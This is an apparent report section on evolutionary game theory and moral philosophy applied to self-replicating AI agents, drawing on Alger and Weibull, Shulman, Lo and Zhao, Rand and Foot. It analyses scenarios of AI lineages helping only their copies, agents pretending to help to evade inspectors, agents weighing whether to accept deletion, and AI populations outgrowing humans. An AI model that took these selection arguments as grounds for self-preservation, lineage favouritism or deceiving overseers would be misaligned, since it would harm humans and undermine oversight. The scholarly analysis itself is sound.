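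The calculation assumes that the recipient's gain doesn't come at the expense of the helper's lineage. If two copies share a server with room for one more agent, and one helps the other fill that place, the lineage gains one member, as it would have without the help. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that in a simple population where offspring stay close to their parents, this competition between relatives exactly cancels the advantage of living among them. Putting copies together therefore favours helping only if the help lets the lineage grow somewhere else.

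Helping can also benefit the helper without assortment if the same two agents keep meeting. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a larger tournament whose entrants knew the first result. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, say this success is highly dependent on the environment, because tit-for-tat never outscores the program it is playing. In their version, each player scores 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a defector who meets a cooperator scores 4 and the cooperator scores 0. With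 a 90% chance of another round, a constant defector facing tit-for-tat averages 1.3 a round, while two tit-for-tat players average 3, so defectors can't spread among tit-for-tat players. But a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors averages 0.9 to their 1, so it can't spread either. A little assortment would be enough to change that, since with these scores tit-for-tat does better than the defectors once about 5% of its meetings are with its own type.

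### Agents that ask what would happen if everyone did the same

In Hamilton's rule and Axelrod's tournaments, each type behaves in a fixed way. In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) instead gave each type a preference, let agents pursue it rationally, and asked which preferences would last.

In their model, agents from a large population meet in pairs and play the same game. An agent doesn't know what its partner wants, although it knows how likely it is to meet each type. It chooses whatever best satisfies its own preference, and almost any preference is allowed, including a wish to ruin the partner. How many copies it leaves depends only on its payoff, written π(x,y) for an agent that does x while its partner does y. One family of preferences turns out to be special:

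u = (1 − k) π(x,y) + k π(x,x)

In Alger and Weibull's model, an agent weighs its actual payoff against the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. The weight on the second payoff is k, a number between 0 and 1 that they call the degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 is purely selfish, while one with k = 1 does whatever would give the highest payoff if everyone did it. They name the k = 1 agent after Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. They find that selection favours the k that equals the degree of assortment.

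The working-paper version, Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2012), explains why. When a rare newcomer does x in a population where everyone else does y, and assortment is *a*, the newcomer meets its own type with probability *a* and a resident otherwise. Its average payoff is then (1 − *a*) π(x,y) + *a* π(x,x), which is the formula for u with *a* in place of k. Residents whose k equals *a* are therefore already doing what would be best for a newcomer, and a newcomer that does anything else earns less than they do.

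Take the earlier case in which helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. If the agent helps, its actual payoff falls by 1 whatever the partner does, and this counts with weight 1 − k. If both helped, each would receive 3 and pay 1, a gain of 2 over neither helping, and this counts with weight k. Helping therefore changes the agent's utility by

−(1 − k) + 2k = 3k − 1

So the agent helps when 3k exceeds 1, that is, when k is greater than one third. Selection favours a k equal to assortment, so this is Hamilton's rule again, except that the agent now helps because of its preferences.

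The theorem only partly settles which motives selection favours, because a newcomer with a different preference does just as well as the residents if it acts the same way. For instance, an altruist that adds k times its partner's payoff to its own also gains 3k − 1 by helping. Selection in this game therefore favours neither the altruist nor Alger and Weibull's moral agent over the other.

They would behave differently in other games. Alger and Weibull describe one, which they credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that we can picture as two agents sharing a job. If one leads and the other follows, the leader earns 2 and the follower 1. If both lead, they get in each other's way and earn, say, 0.5 each. If both follow, neither earns anything. A visitor arrives in a population where everyone always leads. A selfish visitor will follow, because 1 is better than 0.5, and so will an altruist.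 In either case the partner earns 2. A visitor with k = 1 chooses the rule that would earn the most if both agents used it, so it leads at random 60% of the time, and its partner earns only 1.1 on average. The residents would therefore rather meet the selfish visitor. An agent with k = 1 acts on a principle it would apply to everyone, but it isn't concerned with how its partner actually fares.

### Copies that mostly meet copies

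If an AI agent deals with an exact copy of itself in some fraction of its encounters and with a random member of the population in the rest, assortment equals that fraction. (Alger and Weibull derive the same result for graduates who go into business with people from their own school, where they all learned the same values.) If the fraction is 40%, selection favours helping in the example. If copies meet almost only each other, k is close to 1, and an agent will help a copy whenever the copy gains more than the agent loses.

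Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described where this could lead for emulations, software that reproduces a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but those willing to die for copies of themselves would cooperate. If competition had pushed wages down to the price of computing time, even a modest productivity advantage would let the willing emulations outbid the rest. In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent programs in general.

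His argument is a sketch without a formal model, and it relies on a nearly unregulated market. But one of his examples shows how little such self-sacrifice might do for outsiders. Two countries each have weapons that could completely destroy the other in a first strike, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would have a very strong reason not to attack, but this would hardly be a loss for a population of copies that treats deletion and replacement as routine, because the survivors could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace their losses.

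Alger and Weibull's model doesn't give these copies a reason to help another lineage. In the model, an agent has a separate k for each kind of interaction. Someone who deals with relatives at home and strangers in a market would be fairly moral at home and quite selfish in the market. Similarly, agents that work with their own copies and trade with other lineages would have a k near 1 for the work and near 0 for the trade.

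Strangers could still benefit by accident. If an agent with k = 0.4 meets copies and strangers in the same kind of interaction and can't tell them apart, it will help them all, even if most of them are strangers. Strangers would benefit this way only while agents couldn't recognise copies, and software can check whether two weight files match far more easily than people can check a cousin's genes.

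Humans would not benefit even in this way, because a human who receives help does not carry the agent's preferences and cannot pass them on. Help given to humans therefore reaches other helpers no more often than by chance. Assortment between agents and humans is zero, so selection favours a k of zero towards humans. The model also assumes that both partners choose from the same actions and can swap places, which fits two copies of an agent much better than an agent and its user.

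### Whether agents can see what others want

Alger and Weibull's agents can't see one another's preferences. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya had compared hidden and visible preferences in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), assuming that agents meet entirely at random, without assortment. A stable population with hidden preferences behaves as if its members cared only about their own payoffs. If preferences are visible, a population can be stable only if its members get the highest payoff available to two agents that act alike, so a population of pure defectors in a prisoner's dilemma is not stable.

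To see why, suppose some agents help a partner only when they can see that the partner has the same disposition. In a selfish population they don't help the others, so they do as well as everyone else in most encounters. When two of them meet, each gains 2 units in the helping example, so they spread. If preferences are hidden, they can't identify one another. They must either help everyone, which loses them 1 unit almost every time, or help nobody, which is how selfish agents behave.

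Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that a very small chance of seeing a partner's preferences could be enough to make selfish behaviour unstable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on how much an agent learns when it does see something. A clear view in one encounter in a thousand can matter, because an agent can act selfishly the other 999 times and lose nothing. If every encounter provides only a hint barely better than a guess, the selfish outcome stays stable, provided that an agent who switches away from it alone would do strictly worse. This is because a rare newcomer who acted on such hints would mostly help the wrong agents.

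AI agents, unlike people, might be able to show one another their prompts and prove which weights they run on. But matching weights only show that two agents are copies. No one can currently tell from an unfamiliar weight file what an agent will do when helping others would leave it worse off, and an exploitative agent could display a friendly prompt. Visible preferences are therefore more likely, for now, to support cooperation within a lineage than between lineages. Cooperation might extend to outsiders if agents could check one another's dispositions directly, but they would still need some reason to care about partners who have nothing to offer.

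### Helping humans as insurance

Humans currently have something to offer AI agents, because people decide which systems to repair, fund and run. Marginal Revolution had called for a formal model of Hendrycks's claim that included people's habit of reproducing the AIs that please them. Lo and Zhao (2026) provide such a model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated November.

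In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance can either spend all it earns on replication or give up part of its earnings to provide a service to humans, such as maintaining infrastructure. They call the second activity aligned, but they define it entirely by behaviour, so this report calls it "helping". Lineages differ in how often their instances help, and copies inherit this frequency.

Helping spreads only if helpers are rewarded more often than others. Making humans richer or healthier is not enough, because a healthier human population might support more AI instances of every kind, including those that never helped, even though only the helpers would have given anything up. In the model, the reward comes after disasters, when humans choose which instances to restore. Instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them at once.

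The result depends on a few quantities. The chance that such a shock occurs in any one cycle of training and deployment is p. Helping costs a fraction c of what an instance would otherwise have spent on copies. The accuracy with which humans reward helpers is s, so they restore a helper with probability s and a non-helper with probability 1 − s. From this comes r = 2s − 1, which is 1 if humans never make a mistake and 0 if they restore at random. (It plays a part like that of relatedness in Hamilton's rule.) Finally, h is the lineage's own capacity to restore its instances, as a fraction of the human capacity. If humans provide no other rewards, the share of helping that selection favours is

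p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 counted as 1.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when shocks are more common and falls when helping takes more resources. The next term subtracts the protection that non-helpers get from human mistakes, and the last subtracts the protection the lineage can provide for itself.

If p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, a shock comes about once in fifty cycles and an instance gives up a tenth of its output to help.

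- With s = 1 and h = 0, the favoured share is 0.02/0.1, or 20%.
- With s = 0.9 and h = 0, r is 0.8, and we subtract 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12. The favoured share is about 8%.
- With s = 0.9 and h = 0.1, we subtract another 0.12. The result is negative, so selection favours no helping at all.

Selection favours helping 20% of the time, even though helping slows growth in 49 cycles out of 50, because growth multiplies. Consider three lineages of equal size that go through 49 normal cycles and then a shock. Assume that humans are perfectly accurate and that the lineages cannot restore themselves. The lineage that never helps grows fastest but vanishes in the shock, because humans restore none of it. The lineage that always helps survives intact, but at only 0.6% of the size the selfish lineage had reached before the shock. The lineage that helps 20% of the time gives up 2% of its growth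 in each cycle, reaches 37% of the selfish lineage's size, and then loses four fifths of its instances in the shock. It ends at about 7% of the selfish lineage's pre-shock size, roughly thirteen times as large as the lineage that always helped.

With these values of p and c, if human accuracy is below about 86%, helping disappears even in a lineage with no backups of its own. If accuracy is perfect, helping disappears once the lineage's own capacity reaches about a fifth of the humans' capacity. Restoration after rare disasters is thus a weak incentive, and a regular reward works much better. Suppose that in normal times any instance that humans judge helpful also receives extra resources from them, worth a fraction B of its usual output. If rB is at least c, selection favours helping all the time. At 90% accuracy and with c at a tenth, B needs to be only 12.5%.

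### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, a shock hits all instances of a lineage together, but each instance decides independently whether to help. Without that independence, a lineage couldn't keep a fifth of its instances helping in every cycle. Lo and Zhao also work out the case in which all instances act alike, and there selection favours either constant helping or none. For p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and perfectly accurate humans, it favours constant helping only if the lineage's own restoring capacity is below about 0.6% of the human one. This case may apply to exact copies, since identical agents in similar situations may well make the same choice. The similarity that makes copies good partners for one another could also make it harder for a lineage to hedge by having only some of its instances help humans.

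The model also assumes that a shock removes every instance that nobody restores. That is plausible for a system that runs on one company's servers, but much less plausible for open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Somebody will run those weights again whether or not the system has been helpful, so s is near one half and helping brings no advantage. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of past events from which to estimate p.

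The model also assumes that there are only two actions and that shocks are equally likely in every cycle. Most of the results describe where selection leads in the end, and Lo and Zhao's simulations took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to that point. The model doesn't represent agents that plan ahead or firms that choose between agents. It also doesn't represent what an agent wants, so an instance that helps because it cares about people counts the same as one that helps because it was prompted to.

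Lo and Zhao also show how the incentive to help could undermine itself. A lineage can spend its income on its own backups instead of on helping. If helping costs more than the chance of a shock, the share of helping that selection favours drops straight to zero once backups become the cheaper protection. If the AI population grows while humans can repair only so much, each instance can expect less repair, which has the same effect as better backups. Somebody also has to find out which systems have been helpful. If everyone benefits equally from the result, people who leave this work to others do better, and the findings become less accurate.

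Punishing selfish agents does not always favour honest helpers. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which inspectors misjudge one agent in ten, and in which helping reduces an agent's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping inspection by 20%. Honest helpers do best only if a condemned agent loses between about 12% and 56% of its copies. Openly selfish agents do best under lighter penalties, and pretenders do best under heavier ones, because inspectors sometimes condemn honest helpers by mistake but never catch a pretender. The upper limit depends heavily on that last assumption, and inspectors who caught some pretenders could punish more severely without giving pretenders the advantage. Still, the result gives Boudry and Friederich's breeders a reason to improve their tests before they raise their penalties.

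### Enough helping for humans to survive?

The share of helping that is best for an AI lineage may be too small to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that helping adds to human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If a self-directed act does as much harm as a helpful act does good, and these effects can grow without limit, at least half of all AI activity must be helpful to keep the human population from declining. In the example above, selection favours at most 20%. If the AI population can also grow faster than the human population without human help, the human population in the model falls towards zero, even though the agents never stop helping altogether.

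An AI population that can't restore itself is less dangerous. As humans decline, they repair fewer systems, each shock destroys more of the AI population, and humans recover. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us. In this case dependence protects humans from extinction without making the machines kind, and both populations could collapse repeatedly.

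Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values at random to see how often the favoured share would be large enough, assuming that lineages had no restoring capacity of their own. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of the combinations and enough helping in 2.4%. When they added a regular reward of 20% of normal output, selection favoured enough helping in 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges of values for illustration, and they warn against reading the percentages as the odds of human survival. The rise from 2.4% to 36.4% is more informative, since it suggests that regular rewards for helpful systems would encourage helping more than the hope of rescue would.

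### Would selection then justify partial morality?

The argument that AI agents ought to be selfish because selection favours selfish agents relies on the premise that agents ought to have whatever preferences selection favours among them. Combined with Alger and Weibull's result, this premise implies that agents ought to be selfish where assortment is zero, give selfishness and morality equal weight where it is one half, and be completely moral, in their sense, where it is one. The premise covers any preferences that selection favours, so the argument is equally good in all three cases, and anyone who accepts it for selfishness has to accept it for partial morality as well.

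A defender can consistently hold that each agent ought to have the degree of morality that its own circumstances favour. But this gives up ethical egoism, which tells every agent in all circumstances to do what best serves its own good. It also makes an agent's duties depend on facts that seem irrelevant to them. Suppose two agents can each give up 1 unit to give a stranded partner 3. One works in a data centre where the scheduling software pairs it with copies of itself 40% of the time, and the other works where the figure is 30%. On this view, the first ought to help and the second ought not to, though their partners need the help equally. On Lo and Zhao's model, an agent that owed humans some help could remove the obligation by buying better backups.

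The defender may answer, correctly, that ordinary duties depend on circumstances too. A parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger's, but the reasons concern the people involved, since the child relies on her and she is responsible for its existence. We cannot learn from the scheduler's percentages what the stranded partner needs or what anybody has promised it. The percentages affect how fast a disposition spreads, and that is a reason for helping only if we already think that spreading is what counts.

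The defender could also reply that partial morality is really egoism, because an agent that helps its copies is helping itself. This has some plausibility for exact copies. Shulman mentions Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. But he notes that the survey question concerned a person's successor, not a copy running alongside the original. The reply also doesn't cover intermediate cases. An agent with k = 0.4 that can't recognise its copies helps many strangers, and no theory of personal identity makes those strangers part of the agent. If the defender calls this help selfish too, because it spreads, the conclusion that agents ought to be selfish merely repeats the bridge premise.

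People who cite Alger and Weibull's result as a justification for caring about others have to accept egoism wherever assortment is zero. (Others argue that we should distrust egoism because selection tends to produce egoistic beliefs, which is a different kind of argument.) They also have to accept a very thin morality, since the right act in the model is the one that would bring both partners the highest payoff if both did it, and payoffs are measured in copies. Two copies with k = 1 would erase a clinic's records if that doubled their numbers, because the patients' losses are not part of either agent's payoff.

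## Rand and Foot on survival and function as standards of value

We can learn which preferences spread by counting copies, but that doesn't give an agent a reason to want its own preferences to spread. Two twentieth-century philosophers looked for a standard of value in what a living thing needs. Ayn Rand based her standard on survival and concluded that everyone ought to be an egoist. Philippa Foot based hers on a species' way of life and concluded that vice is a natural defect, like shallow roots in an oak. Agents that had to keep themselves running might have needs of the kind Rand and Foot describe. Neither philosopher appealed to natural selection, but others have since tied functions to it directly.

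### Rand's argument from survival

Rand (1964) begins *The Objectivist Ethics* by asking why anyone needs values at all. She defines a value as something one acts to gain or keep, and argues that such action makes sense only for a being that faces an alternative. The fundamental alternative, she says, is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. A stone's matter goes on existing whatever happens to it, but an organism dies if it stops doing what keeps it alive.

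She then asks us to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts, but that nothing can damage, destroy or change. Rand says such a robot could have no values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

Rand adds that lesser goals need an ultimate one. Someone may work for money and want the money for food, but the series has to end in something they want for its own sake. She thinks that for any living thing this is its own life, which it must constantly act to maintain. She concludes, against Hume, that "the fact that a living entity *is*, determines what it *ought* to do."

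A plant pursues its life automatically, but people have to work out what their lives require and then choose to do it. Rand holds that reason is their basic means of survival and infers that they ought to live by thinking and productive work. Her standard is survival "qua man", meaning the survival of a rational being over a whole lifetime, which she thinks rules out living by theft or fraud. Her egoism forbids both sacrificing others to oneself and sacrificing oneself to others, so it wouldn't justify an AI agent in seizing other agents' processors.

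Rand's argument, as Michael Huemer reconstructs it in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, includes the unstated premise that everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself. This bridge premise is already very close to ethical egoism. Without it, a woman could agree that nothing is more valuable to her than her own life and still think that she ought to risk it for a drowning stranger. Huemer also objects that Rand begs the question by assuming that value is always value *to* someone, since many of her opponents believe that some things are valuable without being valuable to anyone in particular.

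### Does having values depend on being able to die?

Unlike us, Rand's robot can't die, and nothing can affect it. Its lack of values seems to come entirely from the second difference. A robot that couldn't die but could fall down a well, get bored there and miss its friends would have good reason to avoid falling in. The IEET, a technology think tank, has published a similar objection, that an indestructible robot with human abilities would still have values and motives for doing great things.

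So the example supports the claim that a being needs some alternative to act on, but not the claim that the alternative must be life or death. A software agent with backups in a hundred data centres is nearly indestructible, yet it can still fail to finish a translation. If it has goals at all, it can have the goal of finishing the translation without any threat to its existence.

Rand's biology is also doubtful. She says that all of an organism's automatic functions serve one goal, maintaining its life, and that a plant cannot act for its own destruction. But selection has shaped some organisms to reproduce in ways that kill them. As wheat ripens, it moves nutrients out of its leaves and into the grain, and then it dies. Pacific salmon stop feeding on their way upriver, spawn and die within weeks.

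### Nozick's objections and a reply

In *On the Randian Argument* (1971), the philosopher Robert Nozick was willing to grant that only living beings can have values, but asked how it follows that life is itself a value. One way to fill the gap is to say that having values is a value, that life is necessary for having values, and that whatever is necessary for a value is also a value. Nozick doubted that having values is a value, and he offered a counterexample to the claim that whatever is necessary for a value is also a value. Being cured of cancer is a value and requires having cancer, but having cancer is not a value.

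Nozick also questioned the step from survival to honest, productive work. According to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a blog post hostile to him, his point is that not everyone could live as a parasite, but some people could, perhaps for their whole lives. The post replies that a parasite has to deceive his host, which makes the host less able to support him, and has to ignore every objection to what he is doing. That is often true, but it shows only that parasitism is risky, since a successful swindler can live as long as most honest people do.

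Nozick invited anyone who had the missing steps to supply them. The Objectivist philosopher Harry Binswanger tried in a 1977 letter, now on the blog Check Your Premises. The following year, Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen published the best-known reply, *Nozick on the Randian Argument*. They say Nozick is wrong to treat life as merely a precondition of value, in the way that having cancer is a precondition of being cured. Nobody seeks a cure in order to have cancer, but living things do eat, grow and shelter in order to live, so life is the end of their activities. Den Uyl and Rasmussen add that every living thing lives as a thing of some kind. The end for a human being is therefore life as a rational animal, and a person who lives as a parasite fails to achieve it however long he survives.

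The reply deals with the cancer example, but it changes what "life" means. The robot was supposed to show that values depend on the possibility of ceasing to exist, and in that sense of "life" the retired swindler is doing very well. To say that he isn't living as a human being should, we need an account of how human beings should live, and the fact that they can die doesn't provide one. Den Uyl and Rasmussen recognised that they were relying on natural ends, and their *In Defense of Natural End Ethics* (1983) defended this interpretation of Rand against further critics. Den Uyl and Rasmussen (2024) insist in *More Different Than You Think* that their own theory, individualistic perfectionism, differs from hers more than a recent critic had allowed.

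### Which life does a copied agent have?

Rand wouldn't have counted today's AI agents as alive, since she reserves life for organisms and describes it as self-sustaining action. An agent that earned its own computing time would come closer to this description. If such an agent did qualify, its own life would be its ultimate value on her view, and we would have to decide whether that life was the continued running of one copy, the continued existence of the weights, or the survival of the whole lineage.

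Suppose that the agent occupies a place on an expensive server. If it agrees to be deleted, the money saved will pay for two copies on cheaper machines. An agent that takes its life to be this running copy should refuse. One that identifies with its lineage should accept, because the lineage gains a member. One that identifies with its weights has no reason to object as long as the file is safe, since it survives either way. Other offers separate the three views further:

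| Offer | Running copy | Weights | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete this copy to fund two others | Refuse | Either, if the file is safe | Accept |
| Shut down every copy in return for permanent storage of the weights | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Retrain all future copies so that they survive better, and erase the old file | Either, if this copy keeps running | Refuse | Accept |

Rand calls stillness "the antithesis of life", and a file in storage does nothing, so the weights alone are a poor candidate for the thing whose life is at stake. The lineage doesn't fit well either, because Rand distinguishes the standard of value, which is what any human being needs to survive as a human being, from each person's purpose, which is his own life. An agent could likewise take what agents of its kind need as its standard, but its purpose would be to preserve its own life, not its descendants'.

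That leaves the running copy, but what makes it the same agent from one day to the next? Rand says that a human life is a continuous whole, in which each day carries the sum of the days before it. An AI agent's continuity would presumably lie in its memory. If an operator pauses the agent, moves its weights and memory to another machine and restarts it there, it seems natural to say it has survived. But the operator could also restart it on two machines at once, and both copies would continue the old one equally well.

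How much the agent loses by deletion would then depend on when it last saved its memory. The two new copies would start with nearly everything it knew if it saved a second ago, but would lack a week of its experience if it saved a week ago. In that case, deletion looks more like forgetting the week than like dying. Rand had no need to consider this, because people can't be copied. But without a theory of identity, the agent can't use her principle to decide whether to accept the offer.

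Selection favors one of these answers over the other. Suppose ten agents accept such an offer every week, ten always refuse, and there is no other way to make copies. After five weeks, the first ten have become 320, and the agents that refuse are about 3% of the population. If Rand's argument works and "its own life" means the running copy, the argument supports a value that selection would nearly eliminate in this environment. If "its own life" means the lineage, the argument fits selection better, but it implies that an agent should give up its existence for others, which is hardly egoism as Rand understood it.

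### Foot's natural goodness

Foot also begins with living things, but doesn't treat survival as the ultimate value. In an interview in Voorhoeve (2009), *The Grammar of Goodness*, she traces her interest in ethics to 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford. The leading moral philosophers then held that moral judgements express attitudes. Foot thought that if they were right, telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" would have no substance, and she spent decades looking for a better account of moral judgement. She gave her mature answer in *Natural Goodness* (2001).

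Foot owed a central idea to her former student Michael Thompson, who had found it in the work of Elizabeth Anscombe. According to Thompson, we use sentences like "Humans have 32 teeth" to describe a life form, which is roughly how a kind of living thing lives: how it develops, feeds, defends itself and reproduces. The sentence doesn't mean that all humans have 32 teeth (very few do), or merely that some do.

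Such a description, together with a fact about an individual, yields an evaluation of that individual. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* gives the example of Annie, an Asian elephant with three legs. The Asian elephant has four legs, so Annie is defective in that respect. Not every departure from the usual pattern is a defect. Foot contrasts the peacock's tail, which the bird needs to attract a mate, with a small blue patch on the blue tit's tail, which as far as she knows plays no part in the bird's life. A blue tit without the patch would be rare but not defective.

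Foot's standard is the life of the kind, not the success of the individual. Levy (2009) points out that a slow deer remains defective even if a faster one runs into a trap. He also cites Foot's examples of a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt, and a honeybee that finds nectar but doesn't dance to show the others where it is. Each is defective even if it never suffers for it, because wolves and bees depend on such cooperation. The lazy wolf might even live longer than the others, so behaviour that benefits the individual can still be a defect by Foot's standard.

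Foot thinks that moral evaluation has the same structure. Human beings can't get much of what they need by force, so they depend on trusting one another's word. Someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him therefore has a defect of the will, much as the wolf has a defect in how it lives with its pack. Her examples include the explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised never to photograph a servant who feared the camera. Miklouho-Maclay could have photographed the man in his sleep without anyone knowing, but he kept his promise.

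Foot claims that "defective" works the same way for wolves and humans, although the facts about each form of life differ. She doesn't claim that something ought to matter to us because it matters to wolves. She also denies that human good consists in surviving and reproducing. In her view, an animal that couldn't reproduce would be defective, but a person who chooses to have no children isn't necessarily choosing badly.

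### What is the life form of an AI agent?

To apply Foot's method to self-replicating agents, we would have to describe how such agents live, which is harder than describing how wolves live. In the market discussed earlier, agents paid for every token and lost nothing by being wrong. By the last round, prompts demanding silence were common and only about one answer in ten was correct. If we based our description on this population, we would describe an agent that answers briefly and is usually wrong. An agent that works out the right answer would then seem defective, because the extra tokens may bankrupt it.

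Foot can resist this conclusion. She says a predator in a zoo may be better off without its fierceness, but that the lack is still a defect because we can't narrow the relevant surroundings as much as we like. We could similarly regard the token market as a zoo for agents that had previously learned to answer questions correctly. But lions also live outside zoos, whereas software agents have only ever lived in surroundings that someone built. Foot also concedes that ways of life change. As foxes move into cities, for example, speed matters less to them. She thinks we can't say exactly when a new norm replaces an old one, and this question would arise constantly for a lineage that rewrites its prompts every generation.

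Even if we could settle what makes an agent good of its kind, such an agent might still be bad for everyone else. A wolf that hunts well with the pack is a good wolf, but it is worse for the sheep than a wolf that hunts badly.

### Functions that come from selection

Foot talks about what a feature does in the life of a species. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a more exact notion of function based on evolutionary history. Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that, on this account, a trait's function is roughly the effect for which selection preserved it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and leave offspring, and so helps explain why we have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that thumps loudly but can't pump is malfunctioning.

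The account fits evolved prompts well. In the token market, the line "Silence is mandatory" spread because it saved tokens, so saving tokens is its function. The line also made answers less accurate, but that did not help it spread, so the inaccuracy is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. A line that became common only by chance, as some must have in the condition without selection, would have no function.

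In *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003), the philosopher William Casebeer made functions of this kind the basis of ethics. He argued that evolutionary history gives human beings functions, and that moral claims are claims about what lets them function well. He gave recent selection more weight than ancient selection, so a trait's function can change when conditions do. His bridge premise is that an agent ought to live in the way that best fulfils its functions. The implications for human beings can sound reasonable, because people have many functions to satisfy together and most of these require other people's cooperation. But for an agent whose whole history is the token market, the same premise seems to imply that it should say as little as possible, whether or not what it says is true.

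### FitzPatrick's objection

William FitzPatrick argues that functions are the wrong foundation for ethics, most recently in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. He accepts that hearts and instincts have functions, but he thinks we have to look at the history of selection to distinguish these functions from useful accidents. Selection favoured traits that spread the genes behind them better than rival traits did. Such traits often benefit the organism, but only because a healthy organism tends to pass on more genes. When the organism's welfare conflicts with the spread of its genes, its design serves the genes.

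Bull elephant seals are huge and aggressive because the winners of their fights get most of the matings. The fights leave many bulls scarred and exhausted, and charging bulls sometimes crush pups. If selection determines a trait's function, a bull that fights this way is functioning properly. But ethics is supposed to have something to do with living well, and it is hard to see why anyone should adopt a standard that such a bull fully meets.

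The objection applies to Casebeer because he takes his functions from selection. It would also apply to anyone who told AI agents to fulfil the functions that selection had given them. The agents' traits would serve to spread copies, which we can't assume is good for the agents, let alone for anyone else. *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?* similarly concludes that combining natural goodness with selected functions leads to implausible moral judgements. The paper argues that this holds for cultural evolution too, which matters here because selection among prompts is more like cultural evolution than like selection among genes.

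Foot can reply that she never used functions of this kind. Woodford (2016) explains that Foot and Thompson base purpose on the pattern of a species' life cycle, not on the history that produced it. A zoologist can see what a peacock's tail does for peacocks without knowing how it evolved. *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, Micah Lott's defence of Foot against FitzPatrick, also distinguishes natural norms from Darwinian functions. Even if fighting belongs to the life of a bull seal, Foot isn't committed to saying that people should behave the same way, because human beings act for reasons and a good human life involves acting on good ones.

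Millum argues in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* that Foot's judgements about plants and animals need an evolutionary account of function, and that adopting one would wreck her ethics. His first claim seems too strong, since people knew the heart's function long before Darwin. But if selection doesn't determine which features of human life set the standard, something else has to. People have always deceived and plundered one another as well as kept promises. Foot picks out promise-keeping because people need it to live well, which presupposes some idea of living well. We have a rich, if disputed, idea of what that means for human beings but almost none for AI agents, so her method is much harder to apply to them.

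### Would a good of its own extend to a thermostat?

Some philosophers use selected functions to explain how a tree, which feels nothing, can have a good of its own, so that acid rain is bad for the tree itself and not just for people who like trees. This is a more modest aim than deriving duties from functions. Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argue that selection makes organisms goal-directed and that whatever promotes their goals is good for them. They see no reason to exclude organisms that biologists design and build. But designers also select the parts of thermostats, cars and thermos flasks for what they do, so if selection gives a tree a good of its own, it appears to give these artifacts one too.

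Basl and Sandler conclude that artefacts such as thermostats have a good of their own. The obvious objection is that a thermostat's goals belong to its makers. In reply, they imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to give their child a strong desire to be a musician. The ambition is the child's own, even though her parents' intentions explain it. Similarly, people breed sheepdogs for their own purposes, but a broken leg is still bad for the dog. Basl and Sandler add that having a good doesn't settle whether anyone has to take it into account, so a person who throws away an old thermostat may be doing something bad for it without doing anything wrong.

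Moosavi thinks the argument fails here. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from seeing, not the eyes. We therefore have to ask who benefits from a function, and we can't learn that from a history of selection. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which a stick floating down a river creates a backwash that pins it against a rock. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, but staying there does the stick no good. Bedau has also argued that populations of clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, yet hardly anyone thinks crystals have interests.

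She herself holds that we can call something a function only if we already assume that someone benefits from it. A car benefits the people who use it, and without them there would be no reason to call carrying passengers its function and making noise a side effect. A tree need not have an outside beneficiary, so the beneficiary must be the tree itself. This view offers a way to avoid Basl and Sandler's conclusion, but it depends on an account of function that many philosophers of biology reject because it builds value into the concept.

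On Moosavi's view, a translation agent that a company runs for its customers is like the car. A lineage that copied itself without supervision would be harder to classify. Suppose its members check each new copy for errors, and this habit spread because faulty copies failed. The check would still work the same way if all the lineage's users disappeared. But the clay crystals show that this doesn't prove that anyone benefits. And if someone does, we face the same choice as with Rand, because the check might benefit the new copy, the agent that made it or the lineage as a whole.

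### From having a good to having values

If a selected agent had a good of its own, its destruction could be bad for the agent and not just inconvenient for its owner. Combined with a moral premise, that might give people a reason to treat it with some care. It would show much less about what the agent itself should value. A woman who donates a healthy kidney to a stranger may lose something by it, but she hasn't made a mistake about what matters. Similarly, an agent could know what was good for it and still have better reasons to do something else.

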